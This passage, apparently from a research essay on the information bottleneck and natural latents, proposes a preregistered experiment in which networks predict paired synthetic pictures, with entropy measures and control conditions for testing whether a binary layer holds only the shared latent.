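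The history can also be read as encouraging, because the 1999 information bottleneck method remained useful after the 2017 account of deep learning was challenged. Alemi and colleagues had already turned the method into a training objective, Kawaguchi and colleagues later repaired the link to generalisation with an extra term, and Goldfeld and colleagues' work on noise turned a disputed curve into a clearer result about clustering. Work on natural latents has shown some of the same resilience, since a false theorem from August 2025 led to a computer-checked proof of the result it was meant to support.

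The bottleneck survived as a definition and an objective, but the account of what ordinary networks do by default mostly did not. The equivalent for natural latents would be to train networks to learn them. One proposal on LessWrong was to train a network so that its inputs are independent of one another given its outputs, with a penalty for keeping more information than necessary, and then to compare the result with the latents that scientists or other networks use. This could produce useful tools even if no ordinary network contains a natural latent, but it would not show that an AI system trained for another purpose shares our concepts.

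### A test that could fail

The warning is specific enough to suggest an experiment. Researchers would draw data from a known distribution and fix the variables, precision and estimator before training a network.

Suppose a program draws pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair show an object with the same shape and colour, chosen from 4 shapes and 8 colours, while its size, its angle and the colours of the walls and floor vary independently in each picture. If you can always tell shape and colour from one picture, their combination is an exact natural latent Λ with 32 equally likely values, or 5 bits. A network takes the first picture as input and has to predict the second. Its middle layer consists of binary units, and the later layers receive only the outputs of those units.

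The binary layer settles the precision, because the network itself uses those zeros and ones. It also makes the information easy to count. Nothnagel and Geiger found that 10,000 samples are enough for ten binary units, so 10,000 pictures for each value of Λ, or 320,000 in all, would do. Two numbers then describe the layer T:

| H(Λ\|T), what the layer misses | H(T\|Λ), what it keeps besides Λ | Interpretation |
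|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | the layer holds the natural latent and nothing else |
| near 0 | large | the layer holds Λ among other things, as any good predictor must |
| large | any | the network has not learned to predict well |

The second column tests the conjecture. Information about the walls or the angle doesn't help to predict the second picture, but the training objective doesn't penalize keeping it. The layer needs spare room because a network with only five binary units could predict perfectly only by using all its capacity for Λ, which would confirm the conjecture automatically. Ten units leave room for 5 bits of irrelevant detail. A reasonable rule, set in advance, would be that the conjecture fails if most of the ten-unit networks that predict well keep more than 1 bit besides Λ, or at least as much as they did before training.

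The estimator needs to be tested before it is used on a network. One test is to build artificial layers for which H(T|Λ) is known, such as Λ plus three random bits, and check that the estimate is 3 bits. Another is to change the program so that the second picture gets a random shape and colour one time in ten. Every combination can then occur, so no exact natural latent exists, and a procedure that still finds one is faulty.

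The experiment should cover convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks, with saturating and non-saturating activation functions in the other layers. Each would need perhaps 20 random starts and more than one initial weight scale. The researchers should report every run, because Chelombiev and colleagues found that averages can hide networks that behave in opposite ways.

Large existing networks have no binary layer to count, so a test on them would have to measure how easily a decoder can recover Λ from the activations. The type of decoder must be fixed beforehand, because a sufficiently flexible one would find Λ in almost any network, trained or not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if every layer gives different inputs different activations, and a few other assumptions hold, one can choose nonlinear maps under which a given algorithm counts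 as a description of the network. Restricting the test to linear decoders is defensible, and an untrained network of the same design can serve as the comparison.

Success on drawn objects would be only a start, because the 2017 results also came from a small artificial task, 4,096 patterns with a neat structure built in, and didn't carry over to networks in general. The next step could use photographs of the same object from two angles, where nobody knows Λ. For two networks with layers T_A and T_B, researchers could measure H(T_A|T_B) and H(T_B|T_A). Both must be small if both layers are approximately natural latents, but both are also small when the two networks keep everything. Researchers would therefore also need to measure the mediation and redundancy errors. They would have to estimate these from samples of photographs, which are far harder to enumerate than drawn shapes.
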